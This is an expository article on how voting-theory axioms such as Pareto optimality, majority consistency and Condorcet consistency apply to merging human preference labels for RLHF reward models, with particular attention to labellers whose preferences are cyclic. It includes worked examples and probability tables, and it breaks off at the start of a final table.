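# Pareto Optimality and Majority Consistency for Human Preference Labels, and the Problem of Cyclic Labellers

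## From preference labels to one ranking

A preference label is a person's recorded judgement that one AI response to a prompt is better than another. Developers of large language models collect these labels because people find it much easier to recognise a helpful or tactful answer than to define one. The developers then combine the labels into a single ranking of responses, or into a numerical score that implies a ranking, and train the system to favour the highest-ranked responses.

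Social choice theorists, who study voting and collective decisions mathematically, have worked on the same task for much longer, and researchers now use their standards to judge how developers merge labels. One standard, Pareto optimality, requires that a response rank above another if every labeller prefers it. Another, majority consistency, requires that a response come first if more than half of the labellers put it first. Voting theorists defined both for people whose preferences form a ranking. People who compare responses two at a time may have no ranking, because the same person can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It is then unclear what the two standards require and whether any method can meet them.

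### Labels, rewards and disagreement

The best-known use of preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between its outputs and fit a reward model that scores preferred responses higher. The reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards outputs with a high reward.

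A labeller (the person in the role of the "voter" in voting theory) typically sees a prompt with two candidate responses and picks the better one. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and others offer an eight-point scale without one. Lambert notes that even when labellers can express how strongly they prefer a response, developers commonly reduce the answer to which response was preferred before they train on it.

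If all labellers shared one standard and differed only through lapses of attention, fitting a reward model would be ordinary statistical estimation. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that RLHF methods assume something like this, a true reward function that human preferences reflect up to noise. Where people really disagree, the assumption fails, and the fit has to reconcile conflicting judgments in one number per response, so some people's preferences will prevail over others'. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats reward fitting as a form of preference aggregation whose rule for settling conflicts is implicit in the training objective.

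Disagreement of this sort is common. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Although OpenAI screened them and answered their questions, they agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time, though not all of these were outright contradictions, because the scale allowed ties. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha regards this as a lower bound because restricting the sample in this way favours easy pairs.

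Some developers explicitly combine people's preferences before training a reward model. For the dialogue dataset described in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), several people independently ranked the same responses, and the project merged their rankings with a voting rule, Tideman's ranked pairs. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent deployments first take a majority vote on each pair. Other developers fit the reward model directly to the individual labels, and the fitting procedure determines how disagreements are resolved.

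### Individual cycles and group cycles

A profile contains every labeller's judgements, stored separately for each labeller so that we can see what merging them does. A labeller is transitive if their labels fit a single ranking. A labeller who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has an individual cycle, and no single ranking fits their labels.

A group cycle is something else. It arises when a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. Three people are enough:

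| Labeller | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A > B > C |
| 2 | B > C > A |
| 3 | C > A > B |

Labellers 1 and 3 prefer A to B, labellers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and labellers 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each of these preferences wins by two votes to one, so the majority preferences form a cycle, even though each labeller in the table has a complete ranking and gives only labels that fit it. The cycle arises because a different pair of labellers makes up the majority at each step. It is usually called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

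The two kinds of cycle are easy to confuse. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, describe the Condorcet cycle as the case where human preferences are not transitive, but they illustrate it with the profile above, where each person's preferences are transitive. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, say more carefully that aggregated preferences can be intransitive even if each individual's preferences are transitive.

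Vote counts alone are often not enough to distinguish the cases. Suppose two labellers each prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and a third has the opposite preference on all three pairs. All three labellers have cyclic preferences, but the counts are two to one for A over B, B over C and C over A, the same as with the three consistent people.

Sometimes the vote counts are enough to show that at least one labeller is cyclic. A transitive labeller can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, because agreeing with all three would make their own preferences cyclic. If all n labellers are transitive, the votes for the three steps therefore add up to at most 2n. In the table above, they add up to six, which is exactly the limit for three people. A larger total would prove that at least one of them is cyclic.

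Otherwise only a full profile can settle the question, and few datasets preserve one. HelpSteer2, a widely used preference dataset from Nvidia, at first contained only mean scores from five annotators; a later update added the individual annotations, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025). Jha planned to compare groups of annotators on four datasets but had to drop two. Outsiders mostly cannot see the data behind commercial systems, and Lambert knows of no open model, as of 2026, whose developers have released all their human preference data together with the methods used to collect it.

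### What the collection method lets a labeller say

Whether an individual cycle can appear in the data depends on what the developer asks. If each prompt has only two responses, there is only one pair to judge, so no cycle is possible. With three or more responses, three collection schemes matter for the theory.

Under complete labelling, every labeller judges every pair. With n responses, each person gives n(n − 1)/2 labels, so three people and four responses produce 18. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat this as a natural special case of a setting where each voter supplies some list of comparisons. Complete labelling is the scheme closest to a classical election, and the one that always reveals a cycle in an individual's preferences. It is also expensive. MultiPref has four labels on each pair, but this counts as complete labelling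 only if the same four people judged every pair for that prompt.

A cheaper scheme gives each pair to one labeller. Xiao and colleagues build their main argument on this scheme, reasoning that a second labeller per comparison would roughly double the cost of annotation. Public data offer some support. One of the four datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) had a single labeller for most comparisons, so only a small subset could be used to measure disagreement. Jha found that no two people rated the same item in PRISM, another preference dataset. With one labeller per pair, individual cycles are harder to tell apart from group cycles. The labels "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" may all come from one person, who then has an individual cycle. They may also come from three people who gave one label each, and none of them has been inconsistent, because a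 single label always fits some ranking.

Developers can also ask each labeller to rank a list of responses. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers between four and nine responses at a time and turned each ranking into all the pairs it implies, which gives 6 labels for four responses and 36 for nine. Labellers placed the responses in slots from best to worst, so they could not enter a cycle. They could declare ties, but the developers dropped those pairs, and the remaining labels were transitive for every labeller by construction. Data of this kind cannot show whether the same people would have produced cycles if they had judged the pairs one at a time.

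Xiao and colleagues cite the InstructGPT procedure as one in which cycles can arise, and add that, to their knowledge, no rule requires labellers to give a strict ranking. They are right that the ranking need not be strict, since ties were allowed. But because each labeller ranked responses from best to worst, cycles can arise only when different labellers' rankings are combined, not within one labeller's list.

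### Borda score, Copeland score and Bradley-Terry loss

Given a profile, the simplest way to rank responses is to count victories. The Borda score, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century contemporary of Condorcet, is a response's total of pairwise wins over all labellers and all opponents. With square brackets that equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false, the score of a response y is

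Borda(y) = Σ over labellers i and opponents z of [i prefers y to z].

The Copeland score counts opponents instead of labels. A response earns one point for each opponent that it beats by majority, however narrow the majority:

Copeland(y) = Σ over opponents z of [more than half of the labellers prefer y to z].

Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which each of three responses wins under a different reasonable rule. Four voters rank A > B > C, four A > C > B, nine B > C > A, four C > A > B and two C > B > A. Each voter's ranking is transitive, but the majorities form a cycle: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The Borda scores are 20 for A, 24 for B and 25 for C, so C comes first. Each response beats exactly one other, so the Copeland scores are all 1. Ranked pairs, the OpenAssistant rule, discards the narrowest majority in the cycle,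 A over B, and puts B first. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first places, puts A first.

Reward models take a less direct route. The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, which ties the chance that y wins against z to the difference of their rewards r(y) and r(z):

P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

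Equal rewards mean an even chance. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. Only differences count, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. The Bradley-Terry loss measures how badly a set of rewards fits the labels, and training consists in making it small:

Loss(r) = Σ over all labels "y is better than z" of log(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

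If y scores two points higher than z, a label in favour of y adds about 0.13 to the loss and a label in favour of z adds about 2.13. Scores that contradict a label add more to the loss than scores that agree with it, and the larger the gap between the scores, the more a contradicted label adds.

Hollender and Kraiczy write this loss as a double sum over voters and each voter's comparisons. The loss adds up labels from different people, and no term depends on who gave them. The three consistent people in the group cycle therefore produce exactly the same loss as the three cyclic people with the same vote counts. Because rewards are numbers, no reward model can have r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A). When the labels contain a cycle, the rewards must contradict at least one of those labels or leave it undecided. How the fitted rewards order the responses depends on the balance of all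 the labels.

### An example with four responses

These difficulties all occur in the following small profile. Three labellers judge every pair among four responses A, B, C and D. Labeller 1 is transitive and ranks them A > B > C > D. Labellers 2 and 3 agree with labeller 1, except that they prefer C to A and D to A.

| Pair | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 | Labeller 3 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | A | A | 3–0 for A |
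| A or C | A | C | C | 2–1 for C |
| A or D | A | D | D | 2–1 for D |
| B or C | B | B | B | 3–0 for B |
| B or D | B | B | B | 3–0 for B |
| C or D | C | C | C | 3–0 for C |

Labellers 2 and 3 both prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle, and they have a second cycle in which they prefer A to B, B to D and D to A. Since they form a majority, the group has these cycles too. This time we can tell from the vote counts that at least one labeller is cyclic. A over B, B over C and C over A get three, three and two votes, eight in all. A transitive labeller can hold at most two of these three preferences, so three transitive labellers could supply at most six votes.

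A ranking has to put one response first, but each of the four loses to at least one other by majority. Labeller 1 would choose A, but the other two prefer both C and D to it. All three labellers prefer A to B, B to C, and both B and C to D.

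## Pareto optimality and when it can be satisfied

All three labellers in the four-response example prefer A to B, so a merged ranking with B above A would contradict everyone. Pareto optimality rules this out. It is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, but it owes its place in voting theory to Kenneth Arrow. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow (1950) proved that no method of merging people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions, which together imply that the merged ranking must follow any unanimous preference.

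### Arrow's unanimity condition

Earlier economists had used a related idea to judge whole states of society, calling a state optimal if no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. Arrow considered this too weak to guide policy, because many states are usually optimal in this sense and society still has to choose among them. He looked for a rule that turns everyone's preferences into a complete social ordering.

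He assumed that individuals are rational, meaning that each can compare any two alternatives and that these comparisons are transitive. Each person therefore has a ranking, possibly with ties, so the theory does not cover people whose own preferences form a cycle.

Unanimity was not one of the five conditions in Arrow's 1950 paper. He derived it from three assumptions. The first is that, for any two alternatives x and y, there is some combination of individual preferences under which society prefers x to y. If x is then moved to the top of everyone's ordering, everyone prefers x to y. The second assumption is that moving an alternative up in people's orderings cannot make it lose to one it previously beat, so society still prefers x to y. The third is that society's choice between two alternatives depends only on how people compare those two. Society must therefore prefer x to y whenever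 everyone does, wherever they rank the other alternatives.

Arrow restated his conditions in 1963, and theorists now usually list unanimity as a separate condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the standard form, called Weak Pareto: if every individual strictly prefers x to y, the social ordering ranks x strictly above y.

The derivation would also work for people with cyclic preferences, for whom moving x to the top means letting x win all its comparisons. A rule that accepted such people would therefore still have to follow unanimous preferences. If everyone preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, the rule would have to return a cycle, which is not an ordering. This contradiction arises without the condition that no single person dictates the outcome, which Arrow needed to show that no rule exists for transitive people.

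### The axiom for preference labels

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies Pareto optimality to reward models. If every labeller prefers response a to response b, the output must rank a above b. In this setting, each labeller supplies a full ranking, so there are no missing labels and no individual cycles.

Real datasets have missing labels, and later definitions differ in how they handle them. Hollender and Kraiczy give each labeller i a set Pᵢ of recorded comparisons, and apply the axiom to the comparisons that appear in all the sets. A pair is then unanimous only if every labeller has judged it and chosen the same response. They also assume that each labeller's comparisons come from an underlying ordering, which excludes cycles. Xiao and colleagues allow missing labels and cycles within a single labeller's comparisons, and treat a pair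 as unanimous if all existing comparisons of it agree.

Both definitions select the same pairs when labelling is complete, but they can differ greatly when labels are sparse. Suppose 100 labellers work on a prompt, and only one of them compares A with B, preferring A. The pair is not unanimous by Hollender and Kraiczy's definition, because the other 99 have not judged it. It is unanimous by the definition of Xiao and colleagues, because the only label prefers A.

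Whichever definition we use, we can collect the unanimous pairs in a set U, writing (a, b) when a is the preferred response. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, then state Pareto optimality for a reward function r as

r(a) > r(b) for every (a, b) in U.

The inequality has to be strict, because if r(a) ≥ r(b) were enough, a developer could satisfy the axiom by giving every response the same reward. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), however, uses a weak inequality for methods that output probabilities. If everyone ranks one response above another, the higher-ranked response must get at least as much probability.

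Researchers usually call Pareto optimality a minimal requirement. It applies only when all labellers agree, so nobody has to weigh one labeller against another. According to Ge and colleagues, every standard voting method satisfies it when voters submit rankings. Even a dictatorship does, since a rule that copies one person's ranking agrees with everyone whenever everyone agrees. Arrow thought it was debatable only under "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes this remark, then discusses the economist Amartya Sen's moral objections.

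The axiom also tends to constrain few pairs, because unanimous agreement becomes less likely as the number of labellers grows, as Hollender and Kraiczy note. If each labeller independently has a 90% chance of preferring A to B, ten labellers will all prefer A about 35% of the time, and forty about 1.5% of the time. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore find the axiom more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles. For example, a response that is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another should get the higher reward.

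### When some ranking satisfies the axiom

A ranking that satisfies Pareto optimality exists exactly when the unanimous pairs contain no cycle. A cycle is a sequence in which a₁ unanimously beats a₂, a₂ unanimously beats a₃, and so on, until the last response unanimously beats a₁.

A cycle makes the axiom impossible to satisfy. A ranking consistent with every pair in the cycle would have to put a₁ above a₂, a₂ above a₃ and so on, and therefore a₁ above itself.

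Now suppose that U contains no cycle. Then at least one response is not unanimously beaten by any other. Otherwise, we could start from any response and keep moving to one that unanimously beats the current one. Since there are finitely many responses, we would eventually return to one we had already visited, completing a cycle. We can therefore build a ranking by placing an unbeaten response first, removing it, and repeating with the remaining responses. If a unanimously beats b, then b cannot be placed while a remains, so a ends up above b. To get rewards instead of a ranking, we can assign the responses descending numbers in the same order.

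Under complete labelling, U contains a cycle only if every labeller has that same cycle. One transitive labeller is therefore enough to make the axiom satisfiable, however many labellers are cyclic, because that labeller's ranking agrees with every unanimous pair. If labels are missing, the guarantee still holds under Hollender and Kraiczy's definition, which counts a pair as unanimous only if everyone has judged it. Under Xiao and colleagues' definition, the guarantee holds only if the transitive labeller has judged every pair in U.

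With three responses and complete labelling, there are eight ways to label the three pairs. Six of them fit a ranking, and the other two are the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A and its reverse. The axiom is impossible to satisfy only if all labellers have the same cycle. If some have one cycle and some have the reverse, no pair is labelled unanimously, so every ranking satisfies the axiom. A transitive labeller is therefore sufficient for the axiom to be satisfiable, but not necessary.

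With four responses, labellers can share a cycle of four without sharing any cycle of three. For example, Ana and Ben both prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. Ana also prefers A to C and B to D, while Ben prefers C to A and D to B. Ana's three-response cycles are among A, C, D and among A, B, D. Ben's are among A, B, C and among B, C, D. They have none of these in common, but their four shared preferences form a cycle, so no ranking satisfies Pareto optimality. A developer who checked only for shared cycles of three would miss this.

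When all labellers share a cycle, even dictatorship can't produce a ranking that satisfies Pareto optimality. If every labeller prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a developer who copies one of them gets a cycle instead of a ranking. Any ranking would contradict at least one of these unanimous preferences. The same is true if there is only one labeller.

The usual proof that Pareto optimality can be satisfied fails if all the labellers are cyclic. Ge and colleagues propose a method that considers only rankings that respect all unanimous pairs. They argue that at least one such ranking always exists, because every labeller's own ranking respects those pairs, but cyclic labellers don't have rankings of their own.

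Nasipuri and colleagues run into the same limit. They require r(a) − r(b) to be at least η, a small positive margin, for each unanimous pair and for as many majority pairs as possible. Their rewards are a linear function of a response's features plus an adjustment for each response, which lets them produce any ranking. When majorities form a cycle, they drop some of the majority pairs but never a unanimous one. They describe their guarantee as free of assumptions about the voters, but it depends on the voters submitting rankings. If A, B and C formed a unanimous cycle, the three constraints would add up to

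[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] ≥ 3η.

The left side is always zero, so the constraints cannot all hold, whatever the adjustments.

A developer who needs only one response might settle for the weaker requirement of never picking a dominated response. A response is dominated if every labeller prefers the same alternative to it. This requirement comes from the older economic notion of an optimal state. Under complete labelling, a single transitive labeller again guarantees that it can be met, because that labeller doesn't prefer any response to their first choice. But if A, B and C are the only responses and all labellers share the cycle, everyone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so every response is dominated and the developer can't pick any of them without violating the requirement.

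A developer can sometimes pick one response without violating Pareto optimality even when every full ranking would violate it. Suppose everyone has the cycle among A, B and C but prefers a fourth response, D, to all three. The developer can pick D, but any ranking of the four contradicts at least one preference that everyone shares.

### When each pair has only one label

Under the definition of Xiao and colleagues, the axiom can also be impossible to satisfy when no labeller is cyclic. If each pair has only one label, every label counts as unanimous, so a ranking can satisfy the axiom only if the whole dataset contains no cycle.

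Xiao and colleagues attribute the difficulty to individual cycles, observing that no method can in general satisfy Pareto optimality if individual preferences may be cyclic. Their example is one labeller whose preferences over three responses form a cycle. A fitted reward model would assign all three responses equal rewards. But they also mention that the three labels could have come from different labellers.

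The three people in the earlier group cycle are each consistent, with the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. If the first compares only A with B, the second only B with C and the third only C with A, the dataset contains A over B, B over C and C over A, and no ranking satisfies the axiom. If all three judge every pair, each pair splits two to one, so no pair is unanimous and every ranking satisfies the axiom.

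Whether the axiom can be satisfied can depend on who happens to label each pair. Suppose the developer assigns each pair independently at random to one of these three people. The labels A over B, B over C, and C over A each have probability 2/3. All three occur together with probability 8/27, and the reverse cycle occurs with probability 1/27. The axiom is therefore unsatisfiable with probability 1/3, even though the people and their opinions stay the same.

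The majority votes that Halpern and colleagues describe can have the same effect, because a developer who keeps only the winner of each vote cannot tell a two-to-one split from unanimous agreement. Collecting several labels per pair and keeping them all makes accidental unanimity less likely, but a cycle can still occur if different people judge different pairs.

Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, had already considered and rejected a version of the axiom that applies whenever all the labels on a pair agree. They imagine a dataset with 100 labels for A over B, one for B over C and one for C over A, so the axiom applies to all three pairs. Even if it only required each winner to score at least as high as the loser, all three responses would have to score the same, but with 100 labels for A over B it seems better to score A higher than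 B.

Their replacement requires A to score at least as high as B if A wins most direct comparisons with B and, against every other response, wins more often and loses less often than B does. Whenever these conditions hold, A has more total wins than B. Ranking responses by total wins therefore satisfies every such requirement, so the requirements can never form a cycle. They prove that Bradley-Terry rewards fitted to the data satisfy this version too.

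The replacement is considerably weaker. In the dataset with 100 labels for A over B, it does not require A to score higher, because B has a win over C and A does not. Noothigattu and colleagues justify it by imagining labellers who have a stable underlying score for each response and make random errors, so it suits people who are consistent apart from noise better than people whose preferences really are cyclic.

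For the three-label dataset with A over B, B over C and C over A, each from a different person, the definitions lead to opposite verdicts:

| Definition | Pairs to which the axiom applies | Rankings that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Hollender and Kraiczy | None, because no pair has a label from everyone | All six |
| Xiao and colleagues | All three | None |
| Noothigattu and colleagues | None, because no winner also does better against the third response | All six |

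Xiao and colleagues state in the main text that reward fitting violates Pareto optimality when each pair has one label, but in an appendix they call the axiom "not well defined" in that setting. Under their own definition, it is well defined but impossible to satisfy whenever the labels form a cycle.

Requiring a label from everyone is closer to what Arrow meant by unanimity. One person's label is no evidence that the others agree, so the usual reasons for calling the axiom minimal do not apply when only one person has labelled a pair. In a sparse dataset, however, there may be no pair that everyone has labelled, and then a ranking that contradicts every label would satisfy the axiom.

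### The verdict on the four-response example

With complete labelling, there is no dispute about the unanimous pairs in the example: A over B, B over C, B over D and C over D. Labeller 1 is transitive, so some ranking must satisfy the axiom, and in fact only one does. A has to be above B, B above C, and C above D, which gives

A > B > C > D.

This is labeller 1's own ranking. The axiom puts A first and D last, although the other two labellers both prefer C and D to A. A is also the only undominated response, so a developer who picks a single response and avoids dominated ones has to pick A.

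When all labellers are transitive, Pareto optimality can never overrule a majority. If everyone prefers A to B and B to C, then everyone also prefers A to C, so any order that follows from a chain of unanimous pairs is itself unanimous. If people disagree about a pair, the axiom allows either order, because each order appears in some labeller's ranking and every labeller's ranking respects all the unanimous pairs. Labellers 2 and 3 are not transitive. They agree with labeller 1 that A is better than B and B is better than C, but not that A is better than C. The axiom still requires A to be ranked above C, which overrides their majority judgement on that pair.

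Proofs that voting rules satisfy the axiom depend on the same connection. To prove it for the Copeland score, Xiao and colleagues suppose that everyone prefers response A to response B. They infer that anyone who prefers B to a third response also prefers A to it, so A beats every third response that B beats. Labellers 2 and 3 prefer B to C but not A to C, so the proof does not cover them.

The result also depends entirely on labeller 1. Without labeller 1, the preferences for C over A and D over A would be unanimous and would form cycles with the other unanimous pairs, so no ranking would satisfy the axiom. If 997 more people joined with the same preferences as labellers 2 and 3, labeller 1's ranking would still be the only one that satisfied the axiom, even though 999 of the 1,000 people would disagree with it on two of the six pairs.

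## Majority consistency and when a majority winner exists

People who object that Pareto optimality can overrule 999 of 1,000 labellers probably think the majority should prevail. Voting theorists have three axioms that protect majorities, and Xiao and colleagues hold that a good method should satisfy at least one of them as well as Pareto optimality. Each axiom applies only under a certain condition, and the four-response example meets none of these conditions.

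### Three majority axioms

A labeller's first choice is the response they prefer to every other. If more than half of the labellers have the same first choice, that response is the majority winner, and majority consistency requires it to be ranked first.

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote. Condorcet consistency is the axiom that such a response must come first. Different people may make up the majority in each vote.

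Pairwise majority consistency applies to the whole ranking. If there is a ranking that, for every pair, puts a above b exactly when more than half of the labellers prefer a to b, the output must be that ranking. Ge and colleagues note that such a ranking need not exist, but that a profile never has more than one. With an even number of labellers, a single tied pair rules it out, because a ranking has to order the pair and neither order has a majority.

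Every majority winner is a Condorcet winner, since the majority who put it first all prefer it to each rival. Condorcet consistency therefore implies majority consistency. Xiao and colleagues use this step to prove that the Copeland score satisfies majority consistency. Unlike their proof for Pareto optimality, this one also covers cyclic labellers, because a labeller's first choice by definition wins all its comparisons.

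No other implication holds between the three axioms. The profiles below, each with three transitive labellers, show why:

| Profile | Labellers' rankings | Output | Satisfied | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | A > B > C; B > A > C; C > A > B | B > A > C | Majority | Condorcet, pairwise majority |
| Q | A > B > C; A > B > C; C > B > A | A > C > B | Majority, Condorcet | Pairwise majority |
| R | D > A > B > C; D > B > C > A; C > A > B > D | A > B > C > D | Pairwise majority | Majority, Condorcet |

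In profile P, A beats both B and C by two votes to one but is the first choice of only one person. Majority consistency therefore allows B to come first, while Condorcet consistency requires A to. In profile Q, the output puts the right response first but reverses B and C, an error that only pairwise majority consistency rules out.

Profile R is the least intuitive, because two of the three labellers put D first but the output puts D last. Pairwise majority consistency permits this because the majorities among A, B and C form a cycle. No ranking can agree with every majority verdict, so the axiom imposes no constraint. Pareto optimality also permits it, since the labellers split two to one on every pair. Nasipuri and colleagues describe Condorcet consistency as a weaker version of pairwise majority consistency, but they also prove that a reward function can satisfy pairwise majority consistency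 without satisfying Condorcet consistency. In one of their two methods, a single cycle removes the constraints for every majority verdict, including those in favour of a Condorcet winner. Their other method drops only verdicts that lie on a cycle, so it keeps all the verdicts in favour of a Condorcet winner, which can't be part of a cycle because it loses to nothing.

### First choices and vote counts

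In both profiles P and Q, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by two votes to one. But A is a majority winner only in Q, where the same two people prefer A to both B and C. The vote counts don't show whether the same people prefer A in both comparisons.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* concludes from this that, even if everyone has a ranking, the share of people who put each response first cannot be worked out from the proportions on each pair. A method that uses only those proportions therefore cannot, for example, choose each response with a probability equal to its share of first choices.

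Such a method can still satisfy majority consistency, without determining whether a majority winner exists, by putting every Condorcet winner first. If it accepts cyclic labellers, it must do this to be majority-consistent. To see why, take any completely labelled profile with a Condorcet winner W and number the labellers. On each pair that includes W, reassign the votes so that the labellers with the lowest numbers are the ones who prefer W. This leaves every count unchanged, but the same group of labellers, more than half of the total, now prefers W on all of these pairs, so W is a majority winner. A majority-consistent method must therefore put W first in the new profile, and also in the original, because the counts are the same.

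The reassignment can leave some labellers with cyclic preferences, so the argument needs a method that accepts cyclic preferences. For these methods, majority consistency and Condorcet consistency are equivalent. One such method is reward fitting with the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on vote counts.

### Which labellers have a first choice

A transitive labeller always has a first choice, the response at the top of their ranking. A cyclic labeller may also have one. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but prefers D to all three, has D as a first choice. If they instead preferred A, B and C to D, they would have no first choice, because each of the four responses would lose to another.

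Whether a labeller has a first choice depends on their top cycle, the smallest group of responses in which the labeller prefers every member to every response outside the group. If the top cycle contains a single response, that response is the first choice. Otherwise it contains at least three, because two responses cannot form a cycle. In that case, every member loses to another member.

A useful benchmark is a labeller who judges every pair by tossing a coin. With k responses, a given response wins all of its k − 1 comparisons with probability 1/2^(k−1). Two responses cannot both do so, since one of them loses the comparison between them. The probabilities therefore add up, and the labeller has a first choice with probability

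k / 2^(k−1).

The chance that the same labeller's choices contain no cycle is k! / 2^(k(k−1)/2), the number of rankings divided by the number of ways to label all the pairs.

| Responses | Has a first choice | Has no cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 31% | 12% |
| 6 | 19% | 2.2% |
| 9 | 3.5% | 0.0005% |

With three responses the two columns agree, because a cycle includes all three and leaves no first choice. With four, one in eight labellers who decide by coin toss has a first choice but a cycle among the other three responses. First choices are therefore more robust than rankings, but even they become rare when a developer shows labellers nine responses and the labels carry no information.

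Coin-tossing also makes winners rarer at the level of the group. With an odd number of coin-tossing labellers, each majority verdict is itself a fair coin toss, so the same formula gives the chance of a Condorcet winner. Here are the figures for three independent labellers and four responses, compared with labellers who each submit a random ranking:

| Labellers | Majority winner exists | Condorcet winner exists |
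|---|---|---|
| Random rankings | 62.5% | 89% |
| Coin-toss labels | 17% | 50% |

The 50% is lower than any population of transitive labellers could produce under the same sampling. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) considers an odd number of voters who draw their rankings independently from one distribution, and finds the distribution that makes a Condorcet winner least likely. The minimum equals the chance that more than half the voters share a first choice when first choices are spread evenly across the responses. That is 62.5% for three voters and four responses, and 31% for three voters and nine responses, compared with 3.5% for coin-tossing in the nine-response case. The proof uses the fact that a response most voters put first is a Condorcet winner, so it requires every voter to have a first choice. Without first choices, the probability can fall to zero, because a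 Condorcet winner never exists if all the labellers share a cycle that includes every response.

As responses are added, the chance of a Condorcet winner also falls at different rates under the two kinds of randomness. *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* (2025) credits Robert May and Lisa Sauermann with the rates for random rankings. With three voters, the chance falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses, so quadrupling the responses roughly halves it. With coin-toss labels, once there are many responses, each additional one roughly halves the chance.

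### Silent, violated and undefined

A majority winner can be missing for several reasons, and they do not have the same consequences for the axiom.

Labellers may each have a first choice without a majority agreeing on one. In the group cycle with the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, each response comes first in one of the three rankings. Majority consistency applies only when a majority ranks the same response first, so any ranking of the three responses satisfies it here.

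A labeller may also have no first choice. If all three labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no response is the first choice of more than half. There is therefore no majority winner, and the axiom does not constrain the ranking, just as in the group cycle. Xiao and colleagues write that the notion of a majority winner becomes "ill-defined" when individuals may be cyclic, because a top-ranked response may not exist. But we can still check whether most labellers prefer a given response to all the others, and in this example they do not for any response. The axiom can still apply when one labeller is cyclic. If the other two put A first, A is the majority winner, and a ranking that puts anything else first violates the axiom.

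Missing labels can leave a labeller's first choice undetermined. Suppose a labeller has preferred A to B and A to C but has never compared A with D. If they have also preferred C to D and their preferences are transitive, A is their first choice. But a labeller who may be cyclic could still prefer D to A. Majority consistency is undefined until someone decides how to treat such cases.

Under a strict reading, a labeller has a first choice only if their own labels show one response beating all the others. Under a looser reading, a response is a labeller's first choice if it is the only one that beats everything they compared it with. Suppose two labellers compare only A with B and prefer A, while a third compares only A with C and prefers C. Under the looser reading, A is the first choice of two of the three labellers, so majority consistency requires it to rank first, although the only labeller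 who compared it with C preferred C. Xiao and colleagues' definition of Pareto optimality requires C to rank above A, so the two axioms conflict.

The strict reading avoids this, but it makes the axiom almost empty when each pair has only one label. No two labellers have then compared the same pair, so no two can both have shown that A is their first choice. With two or more labellers, therefore, no response can be a majority winner. If a single labeller judged every pair and has a first choice, that choice is also the Condorcet winner, and Xiao and colleagues prove that fitted rewards put a Condorcet winner first when each pair has one label. Reward fitting therefore never violates majority consistency here, yet Xiao and colleagues state in a proposition that it fails the axiom. They give a better account in their appendix, where they write that the axiom is not well defined because the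 profile may be incomplete.

Ge and colleagues accept that developers will usually get only a few comparisons per person. One of their suggestions is to fit a reward function to each person's answers and derive a full ranking from it. This supplies the missing first choices, but it also assigns first choices to people whose preferences are cyclic, since a ranking derived from numbers cannot contain a cycle. Their other suggestion is to estimate the unanimous pairs and the majority verdicts by sampling, which is enough to find a Condorcet winner, and so to satisfy majority consistency, without learning anyone's first choice.

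To find a labeller's first choice, a developer need not collect a label for every pair of responses. The developer can run a knockout tournament, dropping each loser because a first choice never loses, and then compare the survivor with the responses it has not yet met. This takes at most four labels instead of six for four responses, and at most 13 instead of 36 for nine. The method does not assume that the labeller's preferences are transitive.

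### A Condorcet winner that is nobody's first choice

Condorcet consistency can still apply when every labeller is cyclic at the top. Consider three labellers and the responses W, X, Y and Z:

| Pair | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 | Labeller 3 | Votes |
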